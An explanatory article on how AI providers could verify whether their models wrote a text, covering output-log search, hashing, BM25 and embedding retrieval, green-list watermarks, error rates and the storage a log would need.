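# Public verification endpoints for text produced by AI models

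## What is a public verification endpoint?

A public verification endpoint is a web page or programming interface that takes a text and reports whether a particular developer's AI model produced it. (In programming, an "endpoint" is an address where software can send a request and get a reply.) The provider, meaning the organisation that develops the model or offers it to users, runs the endpoint or has someone else run it. Its purpose is to establish a text's provenance, meaning where it came from, and in particular which model, if any, produced it.

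Suppose a teacher receives a 300-word essay that doesn't sound like the student who handed it in. She pastes it into a box on an AI provider's verification page. The provider's software then either searches stored copies of the model's output for the closest match or checks the essay's word choices for a hidden pattern that the model leaves in its writing. Either method produces a score. If the score reaches a threshold the provider set in advance, the teacher sees a message that the essay appears to come from the model. Otherwise, she sees that the check found nothing.

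Neither a positive nor a negative result shows conclusively whether a student wrote an essay. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already runs a detector for hidden patterns in text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a positive result means that the text "may have been generated or processed by Claude". If a student wrote the essay in Portuguese and had Claude translate it, the check can come back positive because Claude chose every English word, even though the ideas were the student's own. A negative result is even less informative. The passage may be too short, someone may have reworded it, or it may come from another company's model, which Anthropic's detector can't identify.

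Detectors for text are also mostly not public yet. Anthropic's is in private preview, open to eligible organisations such as regulators, media, fact-checkers and educational bodies, so the teacher's school could apply but she could not just visit a page. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI admits only approved researchers and expert organisations to its text detector. Both companies give the public more access to detectors for other media. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) introduced a page where anyone can upload an image, and later an audio file, to see whether OpenAI's tools made it. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* is a similar page for files, but it does not accept text.

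### Why ask about one model?

A teacher may well want to know whether any AI wrote a text. An endpoint only checks whether a particular model produced it, which is much easier to determine.

The model runs on computers that the provider controls (or that a partner runs for it), so the provider can keep a copy of the output or adjust how the model picks words so that the output carries a mark. Someone outside has only the finished text. A person could have written any sentence that a model writes, so an outsider can at best say that a passage is more typical of one than of the other, and has to revise that judgement whenever a new model that writes differently comes out.

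The methods fall into three families, and only the first two draw on the provider's advantage.

- **Output logs.** An output log is a provider's stored record of the texts its model has produced, with the time of each. Retrieval detection means searching that log for the entry most similar to a submitted text. Researchers had shown by 2023 that this can find paraphrased copies as well as exact ones.
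- **Watermarks.** A watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice, which the model puts in as it writes. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" would do about equally well. A number called the detection key, together with the few words before, settles which one the model picks, and a holder of the key can later check whether a text's choices fit.
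- **Classifiers.** A classifier is a program that guesses from style alone whether a text is AI-generated. Companies such as Pangram sell them, and they need no help from the provider. Among the habits they can pick up on, Anthropic mentions the models' overuse of the word "quietly".

*Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024), a guide for policymakers, lists another approach, attaching signed information about origin to the file itself. This works for a photograph but does little for the teacher, because copying and pasting text doesn't carry over the information attached to its file.

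A log or a key covers only one developer's models. As Srinivasan points out, a person who wants to know whether any AI was involved must therefore try every available detector, and even if all the results are negative, the right detector may have been missing. The approach also needs the developer's cooperation, and it works poorly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer never sees the text those copies produce and cannot stop a user from turning off a watermark.

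### Two ways to be wrong

Models write in tokens, each a word or part of a word. As a rule of thumb, a token is three-quarters of a word, so the teacher's 300-word essay is about 400 tokens. Developers and researchers report a detector's performance at a given number of tokens because a longer text provides more evidence.

Two rates describe an endpoint's performance. The detection rate is the share of the model's texts that the endpoint recognises. The false positive rate is the share of other texts that it wrongly attributes to the model.

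Suppose a model wrote 200 of 1,000 essays and students wrote the other 800. If the endpoint flags 160 of the model's essays, its detection rate is 80%. If it also flags 8 of the students' essays, its false positive rate is 1%. OpenAI reported roughly these rates in October 2026 for its new watermark on psychology passages of 200 tokens. At 400 tokens, with the same 1% target for false positives, the detection rate rose to about 95%.

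A detection rate is only informative alongside the false positive rate, because an endpoint that flagged every essay would have a detection rate of 100%. Providers balance false positives against missed detections when they set the threshold for a match. A stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer students but misses more of the model's essays.

The kind of text matters as well as its length. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) tested SynthID-Text, a watermark from Google DeepMind, on two models, again at a false positive rate of 1%. The detector recognised 39% of outputs at 200 tokens and between 56% and 59% at 400. On computer code it did barely better than chance, because code often has to be exact, which leaves few free choices in which to hide a pattern. OpenAI's figures came from different models and texts, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show which watermark is better.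 The gap does suggest that nobody should assume an 80% detection rate in one setting will hold in another.

Whether a 1% false positive rate is low depends on what happens to the people who are wrongly flagged. Srinivasan thinks even 1% is unlikely to be good enough for education. In the example above, it would put eight students under suspicion for work they wrote themselves.

### The first attempts

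The idea of an endpoint is about as old as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. A Reddit user called Exnur0 described a version of it on the forum r/MachineLearning, apparently within weeks of that release. In the post, Exnur0 mentions that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had banned GPT-written answers, which it did that December.

Exnur0 proposed that companies hash every output of their models and store the hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. To check an essay, the company would hash it and look for that hash in its store. It could also return the date the text was generated, if that posed no security risk. Exnur0 wanted an interface for developers and a simple page for everyone else, free up to some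 level of use. People often copy only part of an output, and the hash of that part wouldn't match the hash of the whole, so companies would also offer a classifier.

This approach has two advantages. The store holds no readable text, and a match on a long passage is close to conclusive because two writers do not independently produce the same 300 words, though a match on "Happy birthday!" would mean nothing. But the first commenter to give a substantial reply pointed out that if one character changes, the hash no longer matches. The same commenter suggested storing a numerical summary of each text's meaning instead, so that the company could at least say it had once generated something a lot like the text for someone. Retrieval detection later took a similar approach.

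Exnur0 conceded that anyone with expertise could get around the scheme, but argued that it would still help at scale. If Stack Overflow could automatically catch unedited answers, its moderators would only have to deal with people willing to put in some effort, hopefully a much smaller group. Another commenter asked why OpenAI would bother, since users who disliked being checked could switch to open-source models. That objection is still fairly strong, and it bears on whether the law should compel developers to act. A third wrongly thought that text couldn't carry a hidden mark because readers would notice any added noise. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, had proposed in 2022 to put the mark in the choice of words, and Anthropic traces its own watermark to that proposal.

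OpenAI first released a classifier. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), dated 31 January, has Aaronson among its four authors. The team further trained a language model on pairs of texts about the same topic, one written by a person and one by an AI, using models from several organisations. Anyone could paste text into a free web page to check it. The page looked like a verification endpoint, but it tried to determine whether any AI had written the text, which is a harder question, and it did not use anything OpenAI could have recorded or marked in its own models' output.

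The classifier did badly on a "challenge set" of English texts, labelling 26% of the AI-written texts and 9% of the human-written ones as likely AI-written. At those rates, if the 200 essays among the thousand are counted as the work of any AI, it would catch 52 of them and wrongly flag 72 human-written ones. A challenge set is presumably harder than ordinary schoolwork, so the real figures may have been better. OpenAI warned that the classifier was very unreliable below 1,000 characters, performed much worse outside English, could be wrong with high confidence about unfamiliar kinds of text, and should not be anyone's main basis for a decision. It also said that no method could tell whether a person or an AI had written a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, because the correct answer is always the same.

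OpenAI withdrew the page on 20 July 2023, less than six months after launch, citing "its low rate of accuracy". It said it was researching better provenance techniques for text, and committed to developing tools for audio and images. Classifiers have improved since, so the 2023 figures shouldn't count against those on sale now. But the episode probably did much to make people distrust the term "AI detector", and it is one reason to keep the two questions separate.

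OpenAI took more than three years to offer anyone outside the company a detector for its text watermark. It did so in response to the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still described text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, quotes Aaronson, who has since left OpenAI, as "gratified" that the law passed but "disappointed" that the public still has no effective detection tools.

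### Who would use one?

Teachers are the users people think of first, and they may be the hardest to serve. A teacher wants to know how much of the work the student did, not just whether a model processed the text. The result "processed by Claude" alone can't distinguish a student who had Claude write the essay from one who had Claude translate it. A generation date could help, for instance by showing that the model produced a matching text the night before the deadline. The teacher also has to judge one student from a few hundred words, and a false positive may seriously harm that student.

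An editor with a freelancer's article is in a similar position but can more freely ask for notes and drafts. Editors would also want to know which passages came from a model so they can check those for invented facts and quotations.

Moderators of a site like Stack Overflow need to learn quickly which of many posts deserve a closer look. They can tolerate missing some AI-written posts, because catching the low-effort majority still reduces their workload. False positives are harder to tolerate at that volume, since a 1% rate on a site with 100,000 human-written posts a day would wrongly flag 1,000 of them.

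Fact-checkers and disinformation researchers often care more about a set of texts than a single one. If forty accounts post similar complaints about a candidate, it helps to know whether one model wrote them all, and on which dates. The conclusion is based on the pattern across all forty results, so it doesn't depend much on any one of them.

AI developers would also like to leave AI-generated text out of the huge amounts of web text they collect to train new models, since training on it can make those models worse. They need a fast check that covers every major provider, but they can tolerate individual errors because a false positive only means discarding one page. Some businesses only need to check for a watermark in text whose source they already know. Anthropic gives selected companies access to its detector so that they can confirm that the Claude text in their own products still carries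 the mark the EU rules call for.

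## How can a developer look a text up in a log of its outputs?

In the simplest method, which Exnur0 proposed on Reddit, the provider stores a hash of every output and looks for an exact match. A computer can find one hash among billions almost instantly, but the lookup fails if a single character of the text has changed. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. The hashes don't show that the inputs differ only by a capital letter, so a program can't find a near match by looking for a similar hash.

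A provider can make hash matching slightly more tolerant of edits by converting every text to lower case and removing punctuation before hashing it. The lookup then still works if someone has changed a comma, but it fails if they have changed a word or removed a sentence.

### Overlapping fragments

A developer can get better results by hashing overlapping five-word fragments of each output (words 1 to 5, words 2 to 6, and so on). A 300-word essay contains 296 of these fragments. If a student changes one word in the middle, five fragments change and the other 291 still match. If she hands in only half of the model's answer, every fragment in that half is still in the log. Search engines have used versions of this method since the 1990s to find near-identical web pages. They often save space by keeping only a sample of the hashes, such as those divisible by 25. About twelve of the essay's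 hashes would remain, which is enough to detect a long copy.

One matching fragment is weak evidence that the model produced a text, since thousands of people write "at the end of the" every day. The provider would therefore report a match only when a large share of the text's fragments appear in the same log entry.

Rewriting defeats this method too. If the student replaces every fifth word, each fragment contains a replaced word, so none match, even though four-fifths of the essay is unchanged. Shorter fragments would still match after more editing, but they would also match more texts by chance. Another AI model can reword a page in seconds.

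### Searching by words or by meaning

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) set out to solve the problem of rewording. They tested retrieval detection with two kinds of search.

One uses BM25, a standard formula from search engines that ranks entries by the words they share with the query. A shared word counts for more if it is rare in the log, so "Sarajevo" counts for far more than "the". Repeating a word adds less each time, and the formula adjusts for length so that long entries don't win just by containing more words. BM25 scores have no fixed maximum, which makes it awkward to set a threshold. Krishna and colleagues therefore used BM25 only to find the best entry, and then computed a similarity score between 0 and 1 from the overlap:

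similarity score = 2 × (words in common) ÷ (words in the submitted text + words in the entry)

If a 300-word essay has 200 words in common with a 300-word entry, the score is 400 ÷ 600, or 0.67.

The other kind of search uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. If each list is treated as an arrow in space, texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the directions are. It is 1 when they are the same and 0 when the arrows are at right angles. The provider takes the highest cosine between the submitted text and any entry in the log, and reports a match if it exceeds a threshold T:

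score = the largest value, over all entries *i*, of (**y′** · **yᵢ**) ÷ (|**y′**| |**yᵢ**|)

match if score > T

Here **y′** is the embedding of the submitted text and **yᵢ** is the embedding of entry *i*. The dot means multiplying the two embeddings number by number and adding the results, and the bars mean the length of an embedding when it is treated as an arrow.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the log holds three outputs with the embeddings (3, 4, 0), (0, 3, 4) and (0, 0, 5), and the teacher submits an essay with the embedding (4, 3, 0). All four arrows have length 5. For the first entry, the dot product is 4×3 + 3×4 + 0×0 = 24, and dividing by 5×5 gives 0.96. The other two entries score 0.36 and 0. If T is 0.8, the teacher sees a match because the highest score, 0.96, is above it.

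Now suppose a classmate wrote her own essay on the same subject, and its embedding is (5, 0, 0). Its highest score is 15 ÷ 25, or 0.6, which is below T, so the lookup reports no match. If T were 0.5, the lookup would wrongly report a match, but it would also catch more heavily reworded copies.

With P-SP, the embedding model that Krishna and colleagues used, two translations of the same paragraph from a novel scored 0.76 on average, while random pairs of paragraphs from the same book scored 0.09. No formula gives the false positive rate for a given T, so the provider has to run a lot of human-written text through the search and pick a threshold that few enough of those texts exceed.

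### The 2023 experiment

Krishna and colleagues tested three models: GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), OPT-13B (13 billion) and a version of GPT-3.5 called text-davinci-003 (175 billion). Each model wrote 300-token answers to 3,000 "how" and "why" questions from the Reddit forum r/explainlikeimfive, such as why almost all boats are white. The researchers stored the answers in a log.

To simulate someone trying to evade detection, the team built DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model that rewrites several sentences at a time. They trained it on pairs of English translations of the same foreign novels, since two translators express the same content in different words. DIPPER has one setting for how many words to change and another for how much to reorder the text, with both at 60 out of 100 for the heaviest rewrites. The rewrites mostly kept their meaning. When three English teachers and editors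 compared 60 rewrites made without reordering to the originals, 81% of their ratings were "nearly equivalent" or better.

For every detector, the team set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human answers to the same questions. This is a fairly demanding test for a log, because the human answers cover the same ground as the model's. Before any rewriting, log search recognised every answer from all three models. These are the detection rates after the heaviest rewriting:

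| Method | GPT2-XL | OPT-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log search, BM25 | 97.8% | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Log search, P-SP embeddings | 87.7% | 85.3% | 85.1% |
| Watermark | 55.8% | 51.4% | not tested |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 32.7% | 21.6% | 38.1% |

The watermark was an early design from the same year, so its figures are a poor guide to the watermarks developers use now. Its detector had identified every answer before DIPPER rewrote them.

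Counting words probably beat comparing meanings because independent answers to the same question mean roughly the same thing, so meaning alone doesn't separate them from a reworded copy. A reworded copy tends to keep more of the original's particular names and terms. When the team pooled all three models' answers into one log, so that it held three answers to each question, the rate for GPT2-XL fell from 87.7% to 75.4% with embeddings, but only from 97.8% to 95.2% with BM25. Adding 43,000 real ChatGPT responses to a single model's log made even less difference.

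BM25 is weak at matching translated text, though. If a student generates an essay in Portuguese and translates it into English with another company's tool, the two versions share hardly any words. Embeddings can match texts across languages if the network has learned from both languages, so a provider would probably want to use both BM25 and embeddings.

The headline figures come from one kind of writing, and the results were worse on a second kind, continuations of Wikipedia passages. There, BM25 recognised 98.0% of the heaviest rewrites for GPT2-XL and 95.3% for OPT-13B, but only 37.4% for GPT-3.5. Embeddings recognised 49.5% for GPT-3.5. Perhaps GPT-3.5 had learned Wikipedia well enough that its continuations resembled the real ones, which would have forced the team to set a very strict threshold. Adding the other two models' texts to the log left the 37.4% unchanged, so crowding from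 those texts wasn't the cause. This is the most worrying result in the paper because GPT-3.5 was the most capable of the three models and so the closest to what people use today.

People trying to evade detection also have better tools now than DIPPER, which made a single pass over each text. Current models can restructure an argument much more freely, so the 96–98% detection rate is probably too optimistic for someone who tries hard to avoid being caught.

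Log search should keep working as models get better at writing like people, because it depends on whether the provider has a record of something similar, however human the text sounds. Some researchers argued in 2023 that detection must eventually fail as model text becomes harder to distinguish from human text. Krishna and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't apply to log search.

### Longer logs and shorter texts

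A log of 3,000 answers is far smaller than a real provider's log would be. Each added entry is one more that a human-written text might happen to resemble, so the highest score for human text can rise but never fall as the log grows. The provider must then either accept more false positives or raise the threshold T and miss more reworded copies.

Krishna and colleagues tested the effect of log size by searching two much larger logs, each with 15 million texts by a model called T5-XXL. One log imitated books from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright works, and the other imitated Wikipedia. They kept the false positive rate at 1%. As the log grew from 1 million to 15 million entries, the detection rate fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for reworded book text and from 90.0% to 80.4% for reworded Wikipedia text.

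The team calls these drops small, which is fair for the book text. For Wikipedia, though, the detection rate falls by about 8 points with every tenfold increase in the log. At that pace it would be about 65% with a billion entries, but nobody knows whether the pace would hold. Each added entry is also another chance for a false match. If every entry has the same small, independent chance of falsely matching a given human text, that chance has to be below one in a billion to keep the overall false-match rate at 1% with 15 million entries.

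No published test of a log of model outputs appears to have used more than 15 million entries. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that generating a billion ChatGPT responses would cost about $1 million, and concluded that only a provider could realistically run a test that large, using its own records. More recent work has used similar methods for other purposes. *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism* (2025) describes how plagiarism detection has moved towards embeddings and fast approximate search, which can find reworded and translated copies in large document collections. *FAID* (2025) stores embeddings of known examples to support a classifier whose performance had dropped by 15–30% on unfamiliar data. Both papers suggest that the search technology can handle large collections, but neither measures how often a provider's log would wrongly match text written by a person.

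Short texts are hard to look up in any log. In a test with 2 million entries, BM25 recognised fewer than 25% of reworded texts when the search used only their first 20 words. The rate rose quickly with length and began to level off at about 50 words. A search is therefore likely to miss a single reworded sentence but may find a reworded paragraph.

Partial copies are also a problem, partly because of the scoring formula. If a student hands in half of a 300-word output, all 150 of her words are in the log entry, but the score is only 2 × 150 ÷ (150 + 300), or 0.67. That is the same score as the full-length rewrite in the earlier example. In the team's tests, the detection rate was 86.2% for an unedited half of an output and 94.7% for two unedited halves of different outputs joined together. The rate was 56.1% when DIPPER had also reworded the joined halves.

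Log search works less well when a person puts a little model text inside a long document of their own. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), by the designers of the watermark in the table above, compared log search with the watermark on passages of 1,000 tokens. Log search did as well or better when a machine had reworded the whole passage, but worse when model text made up only 10% or 25% of the document. The designers' explanation is that the search compared whole texts, so every extra human paragraph made the document less like the log entry. They had an interest in the result, but their explanation follows from how the search works.

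A provider could get around this by splitting both the log and the submitted document into passages, then searching the log for each of the document's passages. A long document would then take dozens of searches, and each one could return a false match.

### False matches

The most basic error peculiar to logs comes from popular questions. If a million people ask a model to explain photosynthesis in 100 words, the log will contain something close to almost any competent explanation, including one that a student wrote unaided. Krishna and colleagues call these semantic collisions and give several reasons not to worry too much. Longer texts diverge quickly, even on the same subject. The search compares the student's text with only the closest entry, so it doesn't matter if many entries together cover everything she wrote. Matching with BM25 also depends on shared words as well as shared ideas.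 These are good reasons when the text is a 1,000-word essay on a topic of the student's choosing, but they are weaker for 100-word answers to standard homework questions, which make up a lot of schoolwork.

Even a correct match may be to the wrong conversation. The closest entry could be the answer another user got to the same question, and then any creation date attached to it would be wrong too.

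A log lookup can also misattribute famous texts, because models can recite passages from their training data word for word. Once a model has recited the Gettysburg Address for one user, the speech is in the log and the endpoint will attribute it to the model. Krishna and colleagues suggest searching the training data too, and treating a text that appears in both places as memorised. This would work for the Gettysburg Address, but less well for a model's own output that someone posted online and the developer later collected to train a new model, because that text would also be in both places. The developer would have to check which copy came first.

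Users' own writing probably causes more trouble. Someone who pastes in an essay and asks the model to fix the commas gets nearly the same essay back, and the log now contains it. The model did produce that text, but a teacher who sees the match will wrongly conclude that it wrote the essay. People could also do this on purpose. Song and Shahabi (2025) point out in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* that a prompt starting with "copy:" lets anyone plant any text in a log, such as a page of *The Hobbit*. A malicious classmate could plant another student's essay before the teacher checks it.

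Song and Shahabi treat a complete log of prompts and responses as the ideal standard for deciding what a model wrote, but only if the log is what they call sound. This means that, for any text fixed in advance, an attacker who can send the model a limited number of prompts has a negligible chance of getting that text attributed to it. To meet this condition, the provider must refuse to attribute any passage that the model was very likely to produce given the prompt. For example, the provider would not attribute a page produced after "copy this page", because the prompt made that output almost certain, but it could attribute an essay produced after "write an essay on the causes of the First World War", because the model could have written an enormous number of different essays.

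This rule also handles the Gettysburg Address and stock phrases, but it is harder to apply because the provider would need to record how probable each output was, or rerun an old model to find out. An easier version would leave out any passage that also appears in the user's prompt. That would handle the student with the commas, though a determined user could get around it by giving the model the text backwards and asking the model to reverse it.

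A user can avoid long log entries by asking for an essay one sentence at a time and including each sentence in the next request. Krishna and colleagues suggest searching prompts and outputs joined together, so that the whole essay appears in one place. But prompts contain users' own writing, so this would bring the essay with the corrected commas back into the search.

### Texts that never reach the log

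A developer can't look up text it didn't store. Some business customers pay for "zero data retention", which means the provider doesn't store their prompts or responses. Song and Shahabi give ChatGPT Enterprise as an example, and count this among the reasons a complete log is unrealistic, along with the liability if private conversations leak. Providers may be moving towards storing less. In *OpenAI年度发布会实录*, the Chinese technology writer 赛博禅心 (2026) says OpenAI's September 2026 launches included Private Intelligence, a service that can carry out safety reviews without storing the content.

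Ordinary users can delete their conversations as well. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues were reassured that OpenAI kept conversations for at least 30 days even when users had opted out of storing their history. Thirty days is long enough to investigate abuse, but not to check an essay that a student generated in September and handed in at the end of term. The provider could keep hashes or embeddings after deleting the text, if privacy law allows it.

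A search can therefore find nothing for several reasons that involve no wrongdoing by the provider, and the teacher can't tell which one applies. The gaps also aren't random, because anyone who wants to stay out of the log can find out which services don't keep one. The EU's code of practice leaves logging optional.

### How large would the log be today?

Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's log would grow by 5 terabytes a month, about as much as a portable hard disk holds. They assumed 2 billion visits a month and 500 tokens of output per visit, or 1 trillion tokens a month at about 5 bytes each.

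ChatGPT has grown a great deal since then. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users across the company's products. The best available figure for how much each user writes is older. According to an OpenAI paper cited by the software company Panto, 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, or about 26 each. If this rate still holds, all 1.2 billion users behave like those ChatGPT users, and each message gets one 500-token reply, the log would gain about 134 billion replies a month, which is 67 trillion tokens or 335 terabytes. That is 67 times the 2023 estimate, but it would still fit on fourteen 24-terabyte hard disks, before backups. If the average reply is only 250 tokens long, seven disks would be enough.

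An index for searching by meaning would take more space than the text itself. With 768 numbers per embedding and four bytes per number, the embeddings for 134 billion replies would need about 410 terabytes.

Chat is only part of the output, because other companies' software also sends requests directly to the models. At its developer conference in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported handling 6 billion tokens a minute from such requests. A year later, Google was handling nearly 32 billion a minute through its own service, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. These figures probably include input as well as output. If a quarter of the tokens are output, Google's log would gain about 1,700 terabytes a month, and OpenAI's would have gained about 320 a month in 2025. Krishna and colleagues put the index behind Google Search at more than 100,000 terabytes,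 so a year of Google's output would be about a fifth of that. This is a lot of storage, but ordinary for a company of Google's size.

Individual usage has also grown. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that one person at OpenAI uses about 100 billion tokens a month, a tenth of the 2023 estimate for all of ChatGPT. Much of that text is presumably code or messages between software agents, which teachers are unlikely to check. A provider could shrink the log considerably by keeping only finished prose of more than 50 tokens.

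Searching a log is harder than storing it. In the team's experiments, each search of 15 million entries took about one second on a 14-core processor. From this they estimated that searching a month of ChatGPT's output in 2023 would take 130 seconds. By the same arithmetic, searching a month of replies at today's volume would take about two and a half hours. Ten thousand such processors working together could cut this to a second, but that is a lot of hardware to answer one teacher's query.

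In practice a provider would use approximate search. Programs such as FAISS, a free library for searching embeddings, can sort the embeddings into groups and compare the submitted text only with the most promising groups. This is far faster than checking every entry, but it sometimes misses the best match. Krishna and colleagues compared every text with every entry, so their detection rates don't include such misses.

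They also suggest letting users restrict the search to a period, which may be the most useful idea. A teacher who set an assignment on 1 November and collected it on the 14th only needs to search those two weeks. Searching fewer entries is faster and makes a false match less likely.

### A log that anyone can search

All of this assumes that the provider keeps the log private and answers questions about it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions*, a policy memo for the US standards agency NIST, proposes a more open approach based on "fuzzy provenance", its term for exact matches to a text elsewhere on the internet. The provenance is fuzzy because a match often hints at a text's origin without proving it.

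A reader would highlight a passage on a website and click "learn more about this text". One heading would show any marks of origin in the text, such as a watermark, and another would list web pages with exactly the same words. If the passage is a claim that ginger is 10,000 times more effective than chemotherapy, the reader might see that it also appears on fact-checking sites and in several dubious social media posts.

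Only the memo's optional extra resembles an output log. AI companies would let search engines index conversations with their free models. Each conversation would have its own web address and show its date. The company would remove personal details and show only the model's side. These records would appear at the top of the search results with a label such as "ChatGPT Record". The memo argues that storage wouldn't be an obstacle, since 200 million weekly users would produce only billions of conversations a year and search engines already work at that scale. OpenAI now has six times as many users, but that doesn't change the conclusion much.

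This has two advantages over a private log. One search would cover every company that took part, so the teacher wouldn't have to try each provider in turn. She would also see the matching record and its date, and could judge whether the match was a whole paragraph or a stock phrase. With a private endpoint, she gets a score and has to trust the company. Making the log public also helps a little against planted text. If someone gets ChatGPT to repeat a politician's speech, anyone can see that the record is later than the speech.

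The search finds only exact matches, so paraphrasing defeats it even more easily than it defeats the watermarks that the memo criticises for this weakness. A reader can search for fragments by hand, highlighting one sentence at a time in the hope that the author left it unchanged, but this fails if the text was thoroughly rewritten. A BM25 search of a private log could still find many of those texts.

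Covering only free models leaves another gap, because the index omits text from anyone who pays for a subscription. The memo proposes this limit to reduce the volume of text and because companies don't want competitors to train models on their best output. It also says that readers might identify a user from the model's answers alone, and suggests showing the answers in random order and removing neighbourhood names.

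The choice about consent may matter most. The memo considers including conversations only when users opt in, or including them by default and letting users opt out. It notes that letting users choose could make the results much less reliable. With opt-in, anyone planning to pass off a model's work as their own would seem to have little reason to agree.

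## How can a watermark show which model wrote a text?

The evidence of a watermark is in the model's choice of words, so a provider can recognise watermarked text without storing anyone's conversations or needing users to agree to a log.

Language models write one token at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

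probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. In *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*, Raschka gives four candidates for the next word in the sentence about cold weather: "grey" (50%), "overcast" (30%), "gloomy" (15%) and "cloudy" (5%). If a thousand users reach this point, about 500 will read "grey" and about 50 will read "cloudy". After "The capital of Germany is", almost all the probability is on "Berlin", so the draw almost always picks it.

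A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so there is no randomness for a watermark to use. Chat services normally run at higher temperatures because users want some variety.

The watermarks described here are applied after the model has produced its scores, so a provider can add one to an existing model without retraining it, and can check a text later without running the model.

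### The green-list watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) starts with a simple scheme. Before each token, the software splits the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and the model may use only green tokens. The split looks random, but the software computes it from the preceding token and a secret detection key. Anyone with the key can therefore repeat the computation and find which tokens were green at every point in the text.

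Someone who writes without the key will pick green tokens about half the time. The chance of picking 16 in a row is 1 in 65,536, so one short sentence would be enough to identify the model. But "Barack" is nearly always followed by "Obama", and if "Obama" happens to be red, the model has to write something else.

The practical version therefore nudges the model towards green tokens without banning red ones:

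1. The model scores every token as usual.
2. The software combines the key with the preceding token (or the preceding few) and colours a share γ of the vocabulary green, usually a quarter or a half.
3. It adds a fixed amount δ to the score of each green token.
4. It converts the scores to probabilities and draws a token.

Adding 2 to a score multiplies that token's weight by e², or about 7.4, before the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1 again. If "overcast" and "cloudy" are green in the weather example, "overcast" rises from 30% to 69% and "cloudy" from 5% to 11%, while "grey" falls from 50% to 15%. The nudge has very little effect when one token already has nearly all the probability. A red token with a probability of 99.9% still has 99.3% after the nudge, even if every alternative is green.

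To check a text, the detector recolours the vocabulary at each position and counts how many of the text's tokens are green.

### How much text does the test need?

The test compares the count with what chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The numerator is the number of green tokens above the expected count. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically varies from the expected count by chance.

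In a 200-token text with γ = 0.5, someone writing without the key would use about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If the text has 130, z is (130 − 100) ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high. In a 50-token text, the same 65% share of green tokens gives a z of about 2.1, which about one in 60 unmarked texts would reach.

| Length in tokens | Green share | z | Chance of a false alarm |
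|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65% | 2.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 100 | 65% | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| 200 | 65% | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 | 65% | 6.0 | 1 in 1 billion |

Quadrupling the length of a text doubles z, because the surplus grows in proportion to the length while the standard deviation grows with the square root of the length. If a school checked 50-token extracts from 800 essays that students wrote themselves and flagged every z above 2.1, it would wrongly flag about 14 essays. With 200-token extracts and a threshold of 4.2, it would most likely flag none.

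Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which gives a false alarm about once in 30,000 texts. They tested the watermark on OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, with about 500 news-style passages of 200 tokens. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, an average of 159.5 tokens were green and the detector recognised 98.4% of the passages. With δ = 1, it recognised 76.7%. It flagged no human-written passages in either test.

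A marked passage is harder to detect inside a longer human text. If the 200-token passage with 130 green tokens sits in a 1,000-token essay, the student's own 800 tokens add about 400 green ones, which brings the total to 530 out of 1,000 and lowers z from 4.2 to 1.9. The detector can test shorter stretches of the essay separately, but each extra stretch adds another chance of a false alarm, so the threshold for each has to be stricter. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) tried this with *TextSeal*, a watermark from Meta, by placing 400 marked tokens inside Wikipedia text. Testing the whole document stopped working at about 4,000 tokens, but testing shorter stretches still found the passage in a 12,000-token document.

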